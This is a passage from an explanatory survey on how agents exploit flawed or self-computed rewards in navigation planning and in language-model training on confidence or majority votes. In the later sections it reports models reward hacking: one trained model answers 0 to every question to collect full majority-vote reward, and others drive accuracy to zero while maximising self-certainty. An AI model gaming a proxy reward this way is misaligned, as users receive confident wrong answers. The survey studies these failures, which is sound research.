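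In a small navigation problem, the researchers assigned the agent a blue goal nine times as often as an orange one. Relabelled imitation learned a nearly optimal route to the blue goal but not to the orange one. Dividing out the average policy fixed the failure on the orange goal. On an existing set of benchmark tasks, this correction raised the median result by only 3%, but it brought gains of 149% when the researchers skewed the recorded actions and 62% when they skewed the choice of goals. They suspect the original benchmark is accidentally easy because its data are so evenly spread.

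They also tested whether every journey should count as a success at something. In a one-dimensional corridor, an agent had to learn to go far left or far right. One version labelled every state except the start as a success for one side or the other. A stricter version counted only the outermost states as successes and the rest as failures, which in effect discarded the journeys that ended in those other states. The strict labels gave worse policies when data were scarce and better ones when data were plentiful. A robot with few recordings may therefore do better with a lenient definition of success, even though it is further from what the designer wants.

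### Arrival judged by a camera

In HER's original experiments, a simulator knew where the object was. A robot with only a camera needs another way to decide whether it has reached a relabelled goal. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *120 Minutes and a Laptop*, let an image comparison decide. Their system, MINav, learns to drive a robot to the place shown in a photograph:

1. The robot wanders for one or two hours under random velocity commands and records its camera images.
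2. DINOv3, a vision network trained beforehand on other images, turns each picture into a list of numbers, its features. It does not change during training.
3. The method relabels the recorded steps with goal images, taken partly from later in the same journey and partly from anywhere in the recordings.
4. A step earns a reward of 1, and the attempt counts as finished, if the last four images are on average similar enough to the goal image.
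5. A policy trains on the relabelled recordings, without further driving.

The test in step 4 is

S = ¼ × (sum of the cosine similarities between the last four images and the goal) ≥ 0.8

Cosine similarity is 1 when two lists of features point in the same direction and 0 when they are unrelated. Averaging the similarities reduces the effect of a single odd frame, but it can also reject a real arrival. If the robot turns quickly and the four similarities are 0.6, 0.7, 0.85 and 1, the average is 0.79 and the robot gets no reward, even though the last picture is the goal image.

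A four-legged robot attempted eight goals in each of three rooms, five times each. These are the success rates with the larger of two versions of DINOv3:

| Room | One hour of recordings | Two hours |
|---|---|---|
| Empty, 60 m² | 85% | 100% |
| Furnished office, 60 m² | 38% | 85% |
| Complex, 200 m² | 38% | 85% |

The best of three large pretrained navigation models reached 25% in the complex room, but those models had no data from the building. On five goals that had already proved reliable, the robot still succeeded every time while a pedestrian walked through the room and in front of the camera.

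In the evaluation behind these figures, Liu and colleagues applied the similarity test with a threshold of 0.75, which they had calibrated by hand against true arrivals, and then checked that every success they counted was real. Training did not include this check. They also used the similarity test to compute the reward by which they chose which version of the policy to deploy, although in simulation that choice agreed well with true success rates.

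The researchers did find that one kind of goal, a close-up view of a wall, made the robot perform worse. Such views contain too little detail to identify a place, so the researchers filtered out images whose features hardly vary across the centre of the picture.

Other weak points can be inferred from the formula. The filter measures whether a view has detail, not whether it is unique, so two identical desks, a row of matching office doors or the two ends of a symmetrical corridor could pass it and score above 0.8 against each other. The right place seen from a few steps too far back might also score above 0.8. If a look-alike desk is five steps away and the real one fifteen, a discount factor of 0.95 makes the look-alike worth 0.77 and the real goal 0.46, so the trained policy would prefer the wrong desk. The confirmed success rates show that this cannot have been common for the chosen goals.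 Liu and colleagues do not say how many apparent arrivals their review rejected, or why the remaining attempts failed.

Other navigation systems also misjudge how close they are to the goal. Milikic, Patel and Frey (2025) report in *VLD* that their learned distance estimate changes as the robot turns and becomes less certain when the goal is out of view. *Compact Vision-Language Navigation in Continuous Environments via On-Policy Training and Route-Bearing Output* (2026) measured overconfidence in a model that follows written directions and separately outputs the probability that it should stop. At the 5,284 points where the model stopped, that probability averaged 0.955, but only 45% of these points were within two metres of the goal.

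Success in unfamiliar buildings stayed between 51.6% and 53.3% for every threshold from 0.6 to 0.9. With a better-calibrated probability, the agent stopped more than five metres from the goal just as often. A threshold only rejects arrivals with a low probability, so it can't separate the goal from another place to which the model gives the same probability.

A much more capable model can make this mistake too. In *GPT-6-Astra Lights Up Embodied Navigation* (2026), OpenAI's general-purpose model passed close to its destination but stopped 12.3 metres away from it, after reporting a fire extinguisher beside a doorway. It completed the same task in two other runs.

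Deng, Yuan and Fang (2026) add a stricter test in *AnyImageNav*. High similarity only triggers a second check, in which a three-dimensional vision model tries to match the goal photograph to recent camera images point by point and work out where the photographer stood. The robot accepts the result if the model's confidence in the match is high enough. The system succeeded in 93.1% of attempts on one standard benchmark and 82.6% on another. The second check should reject many places that are merely similar, but it still relies on the model's own confidence, so a different room with identical furniture could in principle pass.

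## Planning with mistaken distances and impossible targets

A robot that stops at a look-alike desk has misjudged one place. A planner compares many such judgements before the robot moves and selects the most favourable ones, so its plans tend to run through places where the model is wrong. In most of the systems below, the reward is sound because a simulator determines when the agent has arrived. But the agent computes the value estimate itself, and the planner optimises that estimate as if it were a measurement.

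### Remembered pictures as a map

Eysenbach, Salakhutdinov and Levine (2019), in *Search on the Replay Buffer*, began with an agent that could reach nearby goals but not distant ones. It received −1 for every step until it arrived, without discounting, so its value estimate with the sign reversed is a distance in steps:

d(s, g) = −V(s, g)

Their method, SoRB, uses these distances to plan:

1. It keeps a sample of the agent's past observations, usually 1,000, and treats each as a node in a graph.
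2. The value network predicts the distance from every node to every other.
3. SoRB drops any connection whose predicted distance reaches a limit called MAXDIST, which was three steps in the experiments with images.
4. It adds the current observation and the goal to the graph and runs a standard shortest-path search.
5. The agent heads for the first waypoint on the path, then plans again. If the search finds no path, the agent heads straight for the goal.

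In a simulated house, the agent saw a panorama of its surroundings and an image of the goal, and had to come within one metre of the goal. SoRB reached about 90% of goals even when they were 20 steps away, while the success rates of four other methods fell quickly with distance. The researchers also tested SoRB in 22 houses it had not trained in, after collecting 1,000 random observations in each. It reached almost 80% of goals ten steps away and 40% of goals 20 steps away. Without the search, the agent reached fewer than 20% of goals at ten steps and almost none at 20.

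### One false shortcut among five places

Suppose a corridor contains five nodes, A to E, with three steps between neighbours. The goal is at E and MAXDIST is 4. The corridor doubles back, so B and E lie on opposite sides of the same wall. Walking from B to E takes nine steps, but the network predicts two. All its other predictions are right.

| Robot at | Correct route | Steps | Route the search picks | Predicted steps |
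|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | A–B–C–D–E | 12 | A–B–E | 5 |
| B | B–C–D–E | 9 | B–E | 2 |
| C | C–D–E | 6 | C–B–E | 5 |
| D | D–E | 3 | D–E | 3 |

From A, the robot walks to B and then pushes at the wall. Even at C, with the goal six steps ahead, it turns back. Eysenbach and colleagues call such an error a "wormhole", because the plan would require the agent to teleport. Overestimating a distance usually does less harm. When the network predicts 20 steps between two places that are two steps apart, the search drops that connection and takes another route if there is one.

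A search for the shortest route tends to pick underestimates, even when the network's errors are evenly balanced. Suppose that several routes all take 12 steps, and that each estimate is independently equally likely to be three steps too high or three too low. A single estimate is right on average. With two routes, the search picks an estimate of nine steps unless both are too high, which happens a quarter of the time. The chosen estimate therefore averages 10.5 steps. With ten routes, the chosen estimate is nine steps in all but one case in 1,024. The same selection effect makes the highest of many noisy value estimates too high, and it is one of the mechanisms behind Goodhart's law.

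The number of comparisons makes this worse. A thousand observations form 999,000 ordered pairs, so if the network creates a wormhole for only one pair in 10,000, the graph contains about a hundred. A check on randomly chosen pairs would probably miss these wormholes, but a shortest-path search is very good at finding them.

### Three networks instead of one

To remove wormholes, Eysenbach and colleagues trained three separate value networks on the same data and combined their predictions. This raised success by 10% to 20% on goals at least ten steps away.

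They were surprised that the average prediction worked as well as the largest. The corridor example may show why. If one network predicts two steps from B to E and the other two predict nine, the largest prediction is nine and the average is 6.7. Both exceed MAXDIST, so using either one removes the false connection.

This works only if the networks make different mistakes. When the researchers sped up training by letting the networks share their image-processing layers, the predictions became highly correlated and the wormholes came back. MAXDIST also had to be chosen carefully, because a low limit left no path to the goal and a high one let in more underestimates.

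How the networks represented distance mattered more than the ensemble. The distance to an unreachable place is infinite, which an ordinary network cannot output. SoRB's networks instead assign probabilities to a series of possible distances, the last of which means "this far or farther". Without this representation, the agent did worse than one that moved at random.

### Long hops and lucky hops

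Later planners keep the graph but change what a connection costs. Opryshko, Quan and colleagues (2025), in *Test-Time Graph Search for Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, found that a hard limit like MAXDIST often broke the graph into disconnected pieces. They keep the long connections but make them very expensive. Below a threshold τ, a hop costs its predicted distance d. From τ upwards it costs

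d × 1000^(d/τ)

With a threshold of τ = 12 steps, the planner gives a hop of 11 steps a weight of 11 and a hop of 24 steps a weight of 24 million, so it uses the long hop only when it has no alternative. This weighting raised an existing agent's success rate in one giant maze from 0% to 80.9% without retraining. In a similar maze for a four-legged robot, the same agent succeeded 78.6% of the time with a threshold of 12 steps, but only 1.1% of the time with a threshold of 48 and more distant waypoints.

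The researchers also checked whether the distances were consistent with one another. If C to B takes three steps and B to E takes two, then C to E cannot take more than five. Among short predicted distances, violations of this rule averaged between 0.002 and 3.1 steps, depending on the agent. Among all distances, they averaged 575 to 588. This is good evidence that short predictions are mostly sound, but the average could be low even if there were a few wormholes, which are long distances that the network predicts to be short. The penalty has no effect on these. When Opryshko and colleagues inspected failed runs, however, they found that the policy had usually got stuck or overshot on a short hop, rather than followed an impossible plan.

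Chance can also create a false shortcut. In *Escaping Path Mirages in Offline Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, Bae, Hwang and colleagues (2026) studied a maze with two teleporters, each of which sends the robot to one of three exits at random. Some recorded journeys reached the goal quickly through a lucky teleport. A planner that used learned values as distances chose the teleporters for some goals and succeeded about 33% of the time.

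Their planner considers every place that the recordings show can follow a waypoint. The cost of going to that waypoint is the average amount by which these outcomes leave the robot farther from the goal, or infinite if any of them is a dead end. On two sets of recordings from the teleporter maze, this planner succeeded 91.2% of the time, compared with 44.3% with the value-based cost restored. But taken literally, the rule rejects a route with a one-in-a-thousand chance of a dead end as firmly as one that usually fails.

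### Goals that the planner makes up

SoRB's waypoints are at least real observations. Other planners use a generative model to propose states the agent may never have seen, and some of these proposals are impossible. *Rejecting Hallucinated State Targets during Planning* (Zhao, Sylvain and colleagues, 2025) uses a small grid game to distinguish two cases. The agent must cross a field of lava traps, pick up a sword and a shield, and then defeat a monster. It cannot put either item down.

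- A *permanently* impossible target belongs to no version of the game, such as a picture of the grid with no agent in it.
- A *temporarily* impossible target is a real state that the agent cannot get to from where it is now. Once it holds the sword, it can never return to a state without the sword.

About 3% of the generator's proposals were permanently impossible and 5% were temporarily impossible. A planner considers many proposals at once, and if 8% are impossible and the errors are independent, a batch of 24 contains at least one impossible target 86% of the time. Whether the planner chooses it depends on the distance estimate, which is unreliable for such targets. Agents usually learn distances by hindsight relabelling, which uses only goals they have reached, so they never train on impossible ones.

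Zhao and colleagues add a second network, the *feasibility evaluator*, which watches the agent and learns how many steps it needs to reach a target g from a state s. After a step to s′, the estimate moves towards

D(s, g) ← 1 + D(s′, g)

D(s′, g) is zero if s′ matches the target, and infinite if the episode has ended somewhere else. The agent never reaches an impossible target, so D is never set to zero and each update raises the estimated distance. Like SoRB's networks, the evaluator outputs probabilities for a range of distances. If it gives 10%, 30% and 20% to one, two and three steps, the estimated chance of arriving within three steps is 60%.

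The evaluator must be trained on failures as well as successes. Half of its training targets came from the same episode. A quarter came from other episodes in the same maze. This pairs a state where the agent holds the sword with one where it does not, which teaches the evaluator that some targets are temporarily impossible. The generator produced the last quarter, so the evaluator was trained on the same kinds of false targets it would receive during planning.

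The researchers tested the evaluator on three planners:

- **Skipper** builds a graph from proposed states, much as SoRB does from remembered ones. With the evaluator, it chose impossible targets much less often and did better in new mazes.
- **LEAP** searches for one chain of subgoals. It also chose fewer impossible targets and succeeded more often.
- **Dyna** learns values partly from imagined steps. It now ignored an imagined step if the evaluator gave it less than a 5% chance of being possible in one move. Its value estimates became more accurate, and its performance improved.

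Zhao's doctoral thesis, *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025), explains why LEAP is more fragile than Skipper. One impossible subgoal ruins LEAP's whole chain, whereas Skipper can fall back on other nodes. On 12-by-12 grids, LEAP failed so often that the results were hard to analyse, so Zhao moved its tests to 8-by-8 grids.

Rejecting bad targets may not account for the whole improvement. In the sword game, LEAP did best with a training mixture that left out examples from other episodes, even though temporarily impossible targets are the main difficulty in that game. Zhao suggests that this mixture taught the evaluator the distances to ordinary, reachable targets most efficiently. The evaluator can also wrongly reject a safe target, which may leave the planner with riskier ones.

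All these tests used small grids, where the program can check exactly whether the agent has reached a target. Zhao and colleagues also adapted the evaluator to DreamerV2, an agent that plans with learned descriptions of images, but did not have enough computing power to report results. In DreamerV2, the evaluator has to judge whether the agent has reached a target by comparing two learned descriptions, so it could learn that an impossible target is reachable by mistaking a similar state for it.

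### A robot that predicts its own progress

*NavWAM* (Azuma, Miyanishi and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that drives a robot to the place shown in a photograph. The model takes the current camera image and the goal photograph, and predicts the next four movements, two future camera images, the robot's future position and a number between 0 and 1 for progress towards the goal. The robot carries out the movements, and then the model predicts again.

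The progress value does not come from the model's own earlier estimates. For real-robot recordings, the researchers calculated each training label from measured positions:

v = 1 − (straight-line distance to the end of the recording) / d_max

They clip the result to between 0 and 1, and set d_max near the length of the longest recordings. One weakness of this label is that it ignores walls, because the formula uses straight-line distance. If d_max is 20 metres, a robot one metre from the end of the route but on the wrong side of a wall gets a label of 0.95, even if it still has to walk 15 metres. This puts a wormhole (a false shortcut) in the training data, which no ensemble would remove. The labels for the earlier training in simulation avoid this problem by using walking distance.

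The other weakness is that the label always refers to the recording's end, while the goal photograph used in training can come from any later point in the recording. If the route continues in a straight line for ten metres past the photographed spot, a robot standing on that spot gets only 0.5.

These faults could do little direct damage in the reported tests because the value did not choose the robot's actions. NavWAM has an optional mode that generates several candidate plans and carries out the one with the highest predicted value, but Azuma and colleagues left it off for all their main results. Adding the value to the training targets still helped, lowering the error in the predicted path over eight steps from 0.287 to 0.192 on 30 recorded episodes.

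On a real robot in four indoor settings, NavWAM came within a metre of the goal in 19 of 24 attempts. OmniVLA, a larger model that predicts only actions, did so in 14. Navigation World Models (NWM), which predicts the results of many candidate plans and picks the one that best matches the goal photograph, did so in four. On the recorded episodes, raising the number of candidates from 8 to 240 did not make NWM more accurate. Errors in its predictions or scores could explain this, since a wider search cannot correct them, but the experiment did not isolate the cause.

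Azuma and colleagues also published the predicted value from one robot run, in which the goal photograph showed a copier. The value was high for the first few steps, while the copier was in view. By step 8, the robot had followed a gentle curve, the copier was out of view and the value had dropped sharply. The value partly recovered from step 12, as the robot turned back towards the goal area.

The researchers take the drop as a sign that the value depends on the goal and not only on the time elapsed. That seems right, but the drop also suggests that the value partly measures whether the goal is visible, as Milikic and colleagues' distance estimate did. The researchers advise reading the value curve only qualitatively, and a single run is not enough to confirm either interpretation. If the robot had chosen among plans by their predicted value, it might have preferred one that kept the copier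 in view over the curved path it followed.

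## Rewarding certainty: robots that avoid getting lost and language models trained on their own confidence

A reward for low uncertainty, the opposite of a bonus for surprise, can lead a robot to take a sensible detour that keeps a landmark in view so it doesn't get lost. The same reward can also keep the robot beside the nearest wall. When researchers rewarded language models for confidence in their own answers, accuracy often rose at first, but in some runs it later fell to zero.

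### Staying close to the walls

In *Coastal Navigation* (1998), Roy, Burgard and colleagues borrowed an idea from sailors, who stay near the coast when they have no better way of knowing where they are. Their robot, Minerva, guided visitors around the Smithsonian's National Museum of American History for two weeks and covered 44 km. In the museum's large open hall, the walls were often beyond the range of its laser sensors or hidden behind visitors.

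Minerva gave every possible position x a probability p(x) and measured its uncertainty by the entropy:

H = −Σ p(x) log p(x)

Entropy is zero when one position has all the probability, and it grows as the probability spreads out. The planner estimated in advance how uncertain the robot would be at each point of the map. It then looked for the path to the goal with the lowest sum of travel penalty and weighted uncertainty. In one comparison with the same start and goal, the robot drove 109.8 metres along the walls instead of 87.0 metres across the hall, and its average entropy was 3.3 instead of 4.4. The advantage disappeared with longer-range sensors.

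This planner compared only paths that reached the goal, so waiting beside a wall was not an option. A learning robot that earns reward for certainty at every step does have that option. Suppose that its entropy is 1 by the wall and 4 in the hall, which takes twenty steps to cross. Arrival then pays 1 and ends the episode, and the discount factor is 0.99. With a weight w on certainty, the returns are:

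| Reward at each step | Staying by the wall | Crossing to the goal |
|---|---|---|
| Penalty for uncertainty, −wH | −100w | 0.82 − 73w |
| Bonus for certainty, w(5 − H) | 400w | 0.82 + 18w |

With the penalty, the robot always crosses, because arriving ends the penalties. With the bonus, it stays by the wall once w exceeds about 0.002. The two rewards differ only by a constant 5w per step, so they rank every position in the same order, but the constant lets the robot gain reward by waiting. The penalty would also keep the robot by the wall if the robot were completely certain of its position there and w were above 0.011, because waiting would then incur no penalty.

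Roy and Thrun, in *Coastal Navigation with Mobile Robots*, avoided the problem by rewarding certainty only at the goal, where the robot receives a fixed amount minus its entropy. The robot is penalized for the distance it travels and gets no reward for waiting elsewhere.

### Surprise and the dark room

Berseth, Geng and colleagues (2019), in *SMiRL*, made familiarity the whole reward. At each step the agent earns

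r = log p(s)

where p is a model of the states it has met so far in the episode. Without any task reward, their agents learned to play Tetris, avoid fireballs in the game Doom and keep a simulated humanoid from falling. In Tetris, new blocks keep arriving, so an agent has to clear rows to keep the board familiar. In a maze called HauntedHouse, enemies chase the agent until it reaches a safe room. The doors on the way move between episodes, so the agent has to accept some unfamiliar states before it reaches a quiet place.

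The method needs an environment that disturbs the agent. Berseth and colleagues acknowledge that in a static environment it "may trivially find low entropy policies", such as standing still in an empty maze. They suggest identifying such environments by comparing a trained agent with random behaviour. If random behaviour produces states that are almost as uniform, there is little disorder for the agent to reduce.

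Critics have long made a similar objection to the neuroscientist Karl Friston's free energy principle, which holds that living things act to minimise surprise. If that were true, they argue, an animal should find a dark room and stay there. *Active Inference. The Free Energy Principle in Mind, Brain, and Behavior* recounts a recent version by the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith. *Exploration, novelty, surprise, and free energy minimization* sets out the reply from Friston and his colleagues that surprise depends on what a creature expects. Evolution and experience have taught people to expect food and water, so being shut in a dark room would surprise them greatly. *Free-energy minimization in joint agent-environment systems* points out that a bat might expect to spend long periods there.

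The reply works because the creature's expectations already contain its goals. A designer could likewise give a robot a fixed expectation of being at the exit. But Berseth and colleagues' agents learn their expectations from the states they visit, so after enough time in a dark room they would expect darkness.

### Two rewards for a confident language model

A language model writes one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each position it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability and then picks one. In robotics terms, the text so far is the state, the next token is the action and the model is the policy. For mathematics problems, researchers usually reward the model when its final answer matches a known correct one, which is a form of verified success. When they have no correct answers, they can reward the model's own certainty instead.

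*Self-certainty*, the reward in Intuitor, measures how far the model's probabilities are from an even spread over the vocabulary. For a response of T tokens and a vocabulary of V tokens, it is

self-certainty = (1/T) Σₜ KL(U ‖ pₜ)

KL(U ‖ pₜ) = −(1/V) Σᵥ log(V × pₜ(v))

Here pₜ(v) is the probability of token v at position t, and U is the uniform distribution. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one distribution differs from another.

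In a vocabulary of four tokens, self-certainty is 0 if each token has a probability of 0.25. If one token has a probability of 0.97 and the others 0.01 each, it is about 2.1. Raising the most likely token to 0.997 and lowering the others to 0.001 increases self-certainty to 3.8, although the model will almost always write the same token as before. Self-certainty has no upper limit, so training can keep increasing it long after the model's choice of token is almost certain.

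The *majority-vote reward* uses only final answers. The model answers the same question N times, and

r = 1 if a response gives the most common answer, and 0 otherwise

If five of eight responses give 12, two give 15 and one gives 9, the five each earn a reward of 1. Neither formula refers to the correct answer.

### Five rewards on one small model

He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, compared these two rewards with three others. They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base, an open model with 1.7 billion parameters, on about 17,000 mathematics problems and tested it on three sets of competition problems. In the table, qₜ is the probability of the token that the model actually wrote at position t, and Hₜ is the entropy of its choice there:

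| Reward | Formula | What happened in training |
|---|---|---|
| Self-certainty | (1/T) Σₜ KL(U ‖ pₜ) | Accuracy declined gradually |
| Majority vote | 1 for the most common answer | Accuracy declined gradually |
| Probability | q₁ × q₂ × … × q_T | Responses became too short |
| Average log-probability | (1/T) Σₜ log qₜ | Responses filled up with repetition |
| Negative token entropy | −(1/T) Σₜ Hₜ | Responses filled up with repetition |

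The formulas largely explain the last three results. If every token has a probability of 0.9, a ten-token response earns a probability reward of 0.35 and a hundred-token response earns 0.00003, so the model earns a higher reward by leaving out its reasoning.

Averaging removes this penalty on length but rewards padding. Suppose a response has 100 tokens, each with a probability of 0.8, for an average log-probability of −0.22. If the model adds 300 tokens of repetition, each with a probability of 0.99, the average rises to −0.06 but the reasoning is no better.

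On all three test sets, the model trained with the majority-vote reward at first matched or exceeded one trained with the answer key. The majority-vote model's reward then kept rising while its accuracy fell.

For each reward, He and colleagues tried to fix the problem by varying the sampling temperature, the batch size, the number of responses per question and the penalty for moving away from the original model. Nearly every setting eventually made the model worse. Even when they combined the most stable settings, the model collapsed after about 1,000 steps, or roughly four passes through the problems.

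### How accuracy can rise without new knowledge

He and colleagues explain the early gains as *sharpening*: the model gives more probability to answers it already preferred. For the majority-vote reward, suppose the current majority answer has probability p. If training fully optimised the reward, with a penalty of strength β for changing the model, the new probability would be

p′ = kp / (kp + 1 − p), where k = e^(1/β)

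With k = 2, an answer that starts at 40% rises to 57%, 73%, 84% and 91% in four rounds, whether or not it is correct. A real training step moves only part of the way, but in the same direction.

This can still raise accuracy considerably. For example, a model might give the right answer 60% of the time on 70 of 100 problems. On the other 30, it might give the right answer 20% of the time and one particular wrong answer 60% of the time. Its average accuracy is 48%. If sharpening makes it always give its most frequent answer, accuracy rises to 70%, although the model has not learned to solve any problem it used to get mostly wrong. If the first group had 30 problems and the second had 70, accuracy would fall from 32% to 30%.

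To see this on single problems, He and colleagues trained the model separately on each of 25 problems, with average log-probability as the reward. Its top answer went from wrong to right on two problems and from right to wrong on one. On the other 22, it became more confident of the answer it already had.

Sharpening alone does not explain the later collapse. He and colleagues prove that the majority answer's probability approaches 1, assuming that the majority answer to each question never changes. If that held throughout training, accuracy in the example would level off at 70%. It can fall much further only if the majority answer changes on some questions. One possible cause is that all questions share the same network, so a way of answering that earns reward on many of them can spread to the rest.

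*Learning to Reason with Selective Internal Feedback* proves that self-certainty can produce both the rise and the fall even on a single question. In its example, the first token decides whether the response is right, and the model becomes more certain after some first tokens than after others. Training gradually shifts probability towards responses with higher certainty:

| Kind of response | Certainty after the first token | At the start | Later | Later still | Near the end |
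|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hesitant and wrong | 0 | 80% | 24% | 2% | under 1% |
| Fairly confident and right | 1 | 19% | 52% | 25% | 4% |
| Very confident and wrong | 2 | 1% | 24% | 73% | 96% |

At first, training mostly replaces hesitant wrong responses with right ones, because very confident wrong ones are rare. As training continues, the advantage of the most confident responses compounds until they take over. Confidence was a useful guide among the responses the model usually gave at the start, but its most confident response was a rare mistake. The example is deliberately simple and omits the penalty for changing the model, so it shows that a collapse is possible, not that every real one happens this way.

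### Certainty up, accuracy down to zero

The same October 2026 paper reports this pattern in real training runs. The researchers trained Qwen3-1.7B on about 7,400 problems from MATH, a standard collection of competition mathematics, with self-certainty as the only reward. Between steps 30 and 80, average self-certainty rose from 55.03 to 61.54, while accuracy on held-out problems fell from 73.43% to zero. In a run with Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, accuracy also fell to zero as self-certainty rose.

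The speed of the collapse varies. In another comparison in the same paper, accuracy under the self-certainty reward fell only from a peak of 69.7% to 62.7%. The fall to zero therefore shows how badly the reward can fail, but not how far accuracy usually drops.

In one example, the model had to add up the proper divisors of 284 (the divisors smaller than the number itself), then add up the proper divisors of that total. An early version of the model listed 1, 2, 4, 71 and 142, added them to get 220, and reached the correct answer, 284. The final version calculated that 284 divided by 2 is 142 but left 142 out of its list. It rechecked the list repeatedly, missed the omission each time, and continued with the wrong sum, 78. Its response was longer than the early version's, and its average self-certainty was higher, at 101.60 compared with 93.74.

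The researchers tested whether simpler changes would prevent the collapse. Randomly discarding 10%, 20% or 40% of the responses before each update led to final accuracies of 0%, 3% and 15%. Another version gave a reward of 1 to the two most certain responses out of eight and nothing to the rest. Its accuracy peaked at 75.89%, higher than with the original reward, but ended at 6.14%, so unusually large rewards were not the only cause of the collapse. Each version was run only once, but all four declined steeply.

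### Answering zero to everything

The majority-vote reward has a simpler failure. Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, used it to train Qwen2.5-3B on science questions. Performance improved at first, then collapsed after about 500 steps. By step 846, the model gave 0 as its final answer to every question. Since all its responses agreed, each earned the full reward of 1.

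The model could still work out the answers. When asked how to prepare a sugar solution, it correctly calculated that the solution needed 68.4 grams of sucrose. When asked for the maximum speed of a wheel, it wrote the right formula in its reasoning. But it ended both responses with 0.

A language model that always answers 0 is like an agent that stays in a dark room. It earns 1 per response, the same as a model that answers every question correctly and consistently, and a constant answer is probably much easier to learn. In Tetris, new blocks soon disturb an agent that does nothing, but new science questions don't lower the reward of a model that always answers 0.

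Rahman and colleagues also trained models with answer keys in which they had replaced a share of the correct answers with the model's own most common wrong answers. Qwen models still improved in mathematics and science when up to 70% of the key was wrong. Such a key is less accurate than many majority votes, but unlike a majority vote, it stays the same when the model changes its answers. A model that answered 0 to everything would earn reward only on the few questions where the key's answer is 0.

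### Where the early gains hold

These rewards can improve a model under the right conditions. The most important condition is that the model is already mostly right. In Rahman and colleagues' experiments, majority voting helped Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, which had extra training in mathematics, on mathematics and science, but the other models eventually got worse. Self-certainty failed in every setting, even with the mathematics model.

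Extra training beforehand can help a weaker model benefit from the majority-vote reward. Rahman and colleagues trained the base version of Llama-3.2-3B on about 52 billion more tokens of mathematical text and taught it to imitate detailed worked solutions. The model then improved substantially under that reward. When the worked solutions gave only the final write-up without the reasoning, the extra mathematical text was not enough to produce this improvement.

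Training on fewer problems also makes the model less likely to exploit the reward. He and colleagues trained models for 600 steps on different numbers of problems. The model stayed stable with 32 or 128 problems but learned to exploit the reward with 512 or more. When they repeated the runs for the smaller sets with three random seeds, the model never collapsed with 32 problems and always did with 512. After 600 steps with 32 problems, it had also moved only about half as far from the original model.

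This suits *test-time training*, in which a model practises on the questions it has to answer, without seeing the answers. Majority-vote training on 40 competition problems improved accuracy on those problems and on a separate set, and the gains lasted. In this setting, the model only has to become more consistent on a few questions, not keep improving indefinitely.

He and colleagues complicate this explanation with an experiment on 32 training problems for which the majority answer was nearly always wrong. After 100 steps, every majority answer was wrong, yet accuracy on two separate test sets had improved. The reward cannot have helped by identifying right answers to the training problems. One explanation, which they cite from earlier work, is that models learn early in training to present answers in the expected format. Rahman and colleagues note earlier reports that random or incorrect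 rewards sometimes work as well as correct ones. An early gain in accuracy is real, but it is therefore weak evidence that the reward measures correctness.

The time to collapse may help predict how much a model will gain from ordinary training on correct answers. He and colleagues measured the step at which fewer than 1% of the majority-vote rewards were accurate, and found that models that lasted longer also gained more from ordinary training. The test used less than a fifth of the computation of full training, but they tried it on only seven models. The paper describes the test as needing no correct answers, but it defines an accurate reward by comparison with the true one, so running the test as defined does require them.

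### Letting the model check its work

He et al. tried to exploit the fact that checking a solution is often easier than finding one. In the Countdown task, a model must combine given numbers into an arithmetic expression that equals a target. The model wrote an expression, then judged whether it was correct in response to a second prompt, and this judgment became the reward.

This worked much better than rewarding average log-probability. Around step 200, the reward became less accurate as the model began to exploit its own checks, but its accuracy then recovered, and the share of correct solutions kept rising. A version of the model trained to follow instructions started above 60% accuracy and passed 80%.

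He and colleagues classify this reward as external because checking arithmetic does not depend on how confident the model was when it wrote the answer. But the model still computes the reward itself, so the reward depends on how well the model checks. The base version learned with only one of the two checking prompts the researchers tried. For Countdown, a short program could evaluate the expression instead, and persuasive text would not affect its result.

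### What selective feedback adds

*Selective Internal Feedback* (SIF), the method that gives the October paper its title, keeps self-certainty as the signal but uses it more cautiously. A response can have a high average even if the model was very unsure at some points. SIF therefore compares responses at several levels of certainty:

1. The model writes eight responses to a question. SIF excludes any shorter than 550 tokens.
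2. For each remaining response, SIF sorts the tokens from most to least certain and calculates the average certainty in ten windows of 100 tokens, spread evenly over this ranking.
3. One response beats another if its average is higher in at least eight of the ten windows.
4. A response earns 1 if it beats at least three quarters of the others, and 0 otherwise.
5. If all the responses to a question earn the same reward, SIF skips that question.

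If all eight responses are long enough, a winner has to beat at least six of the other seven. A response with a few extremely certain passages can no longer win on those alone, and a question without a clear winner does not change the model.

The researchers trained three models on MATH for 115 steps and tested them on twelve sets of mathematics and science questions. The table gives average accuracy in per cent. For SIF it uses the final version of each model, and for the other methods the version that did best on held-out problems during training:

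| Model | Before training | Self-certainty | Majority vote | SIF | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 24.7 | 24.9 | 27.1 | 26.2 | 27.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 24.0 | 34.5 | 35.6 | 39.2 | 36.1 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 39.2 | 43.5 | 43.7 | 45.3 | 43.8 |

SIF did better than plain self-certainty on all three models, even though the comparison favoured the other methods by using their best versions. On both Qwen models it also did better than training on correct answers. A confidence signal is unlikely to be more accurate than an answer key, so some of SIF's advantage there probably comes from something else, such as which responses it leaves out. The minimum length does not explain all of SIF's advantage, because adding it to plain self-certainty left final accuracy at 65.2% in a test on MATH, compared with 72.7% for SIF.

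The comparison across windows seems to matter mainly in longer training. In a 40-step test, the researchers removed the windows and the minimum length, and ranked responses by average certainty alone. A response had to beat three quarters of the others to be rewarded, so only the two most certain of the eight were. Average accuracy over five test sets was 46.75%, almost the same as full SIF's 47.24%. But the same rule ended at 6.14% after 115 steps on MATH. The two tests used different training problems, so the comparison is not exact, but it suggests that a short test can miss the failure SIF was built to prevent.

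SIF's accuracy on the problems in its training batches also fell, from 75.2% midway through training to 71.1% at the end, while accuracy with plain self-certainty fell from 68.6% to 24.6%. The runs lasted 115 steps, while the most stable settings of He and colleagues took about 1,000 steps to fail, so SIF may have delayed the collapse without removing its cause. Its reward still contains no information about which answers are right, so a confident mistake that wins in enough windows gets the same reward as a correct solution.

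## A correct reward and still the wrong goal: coin and maze agents

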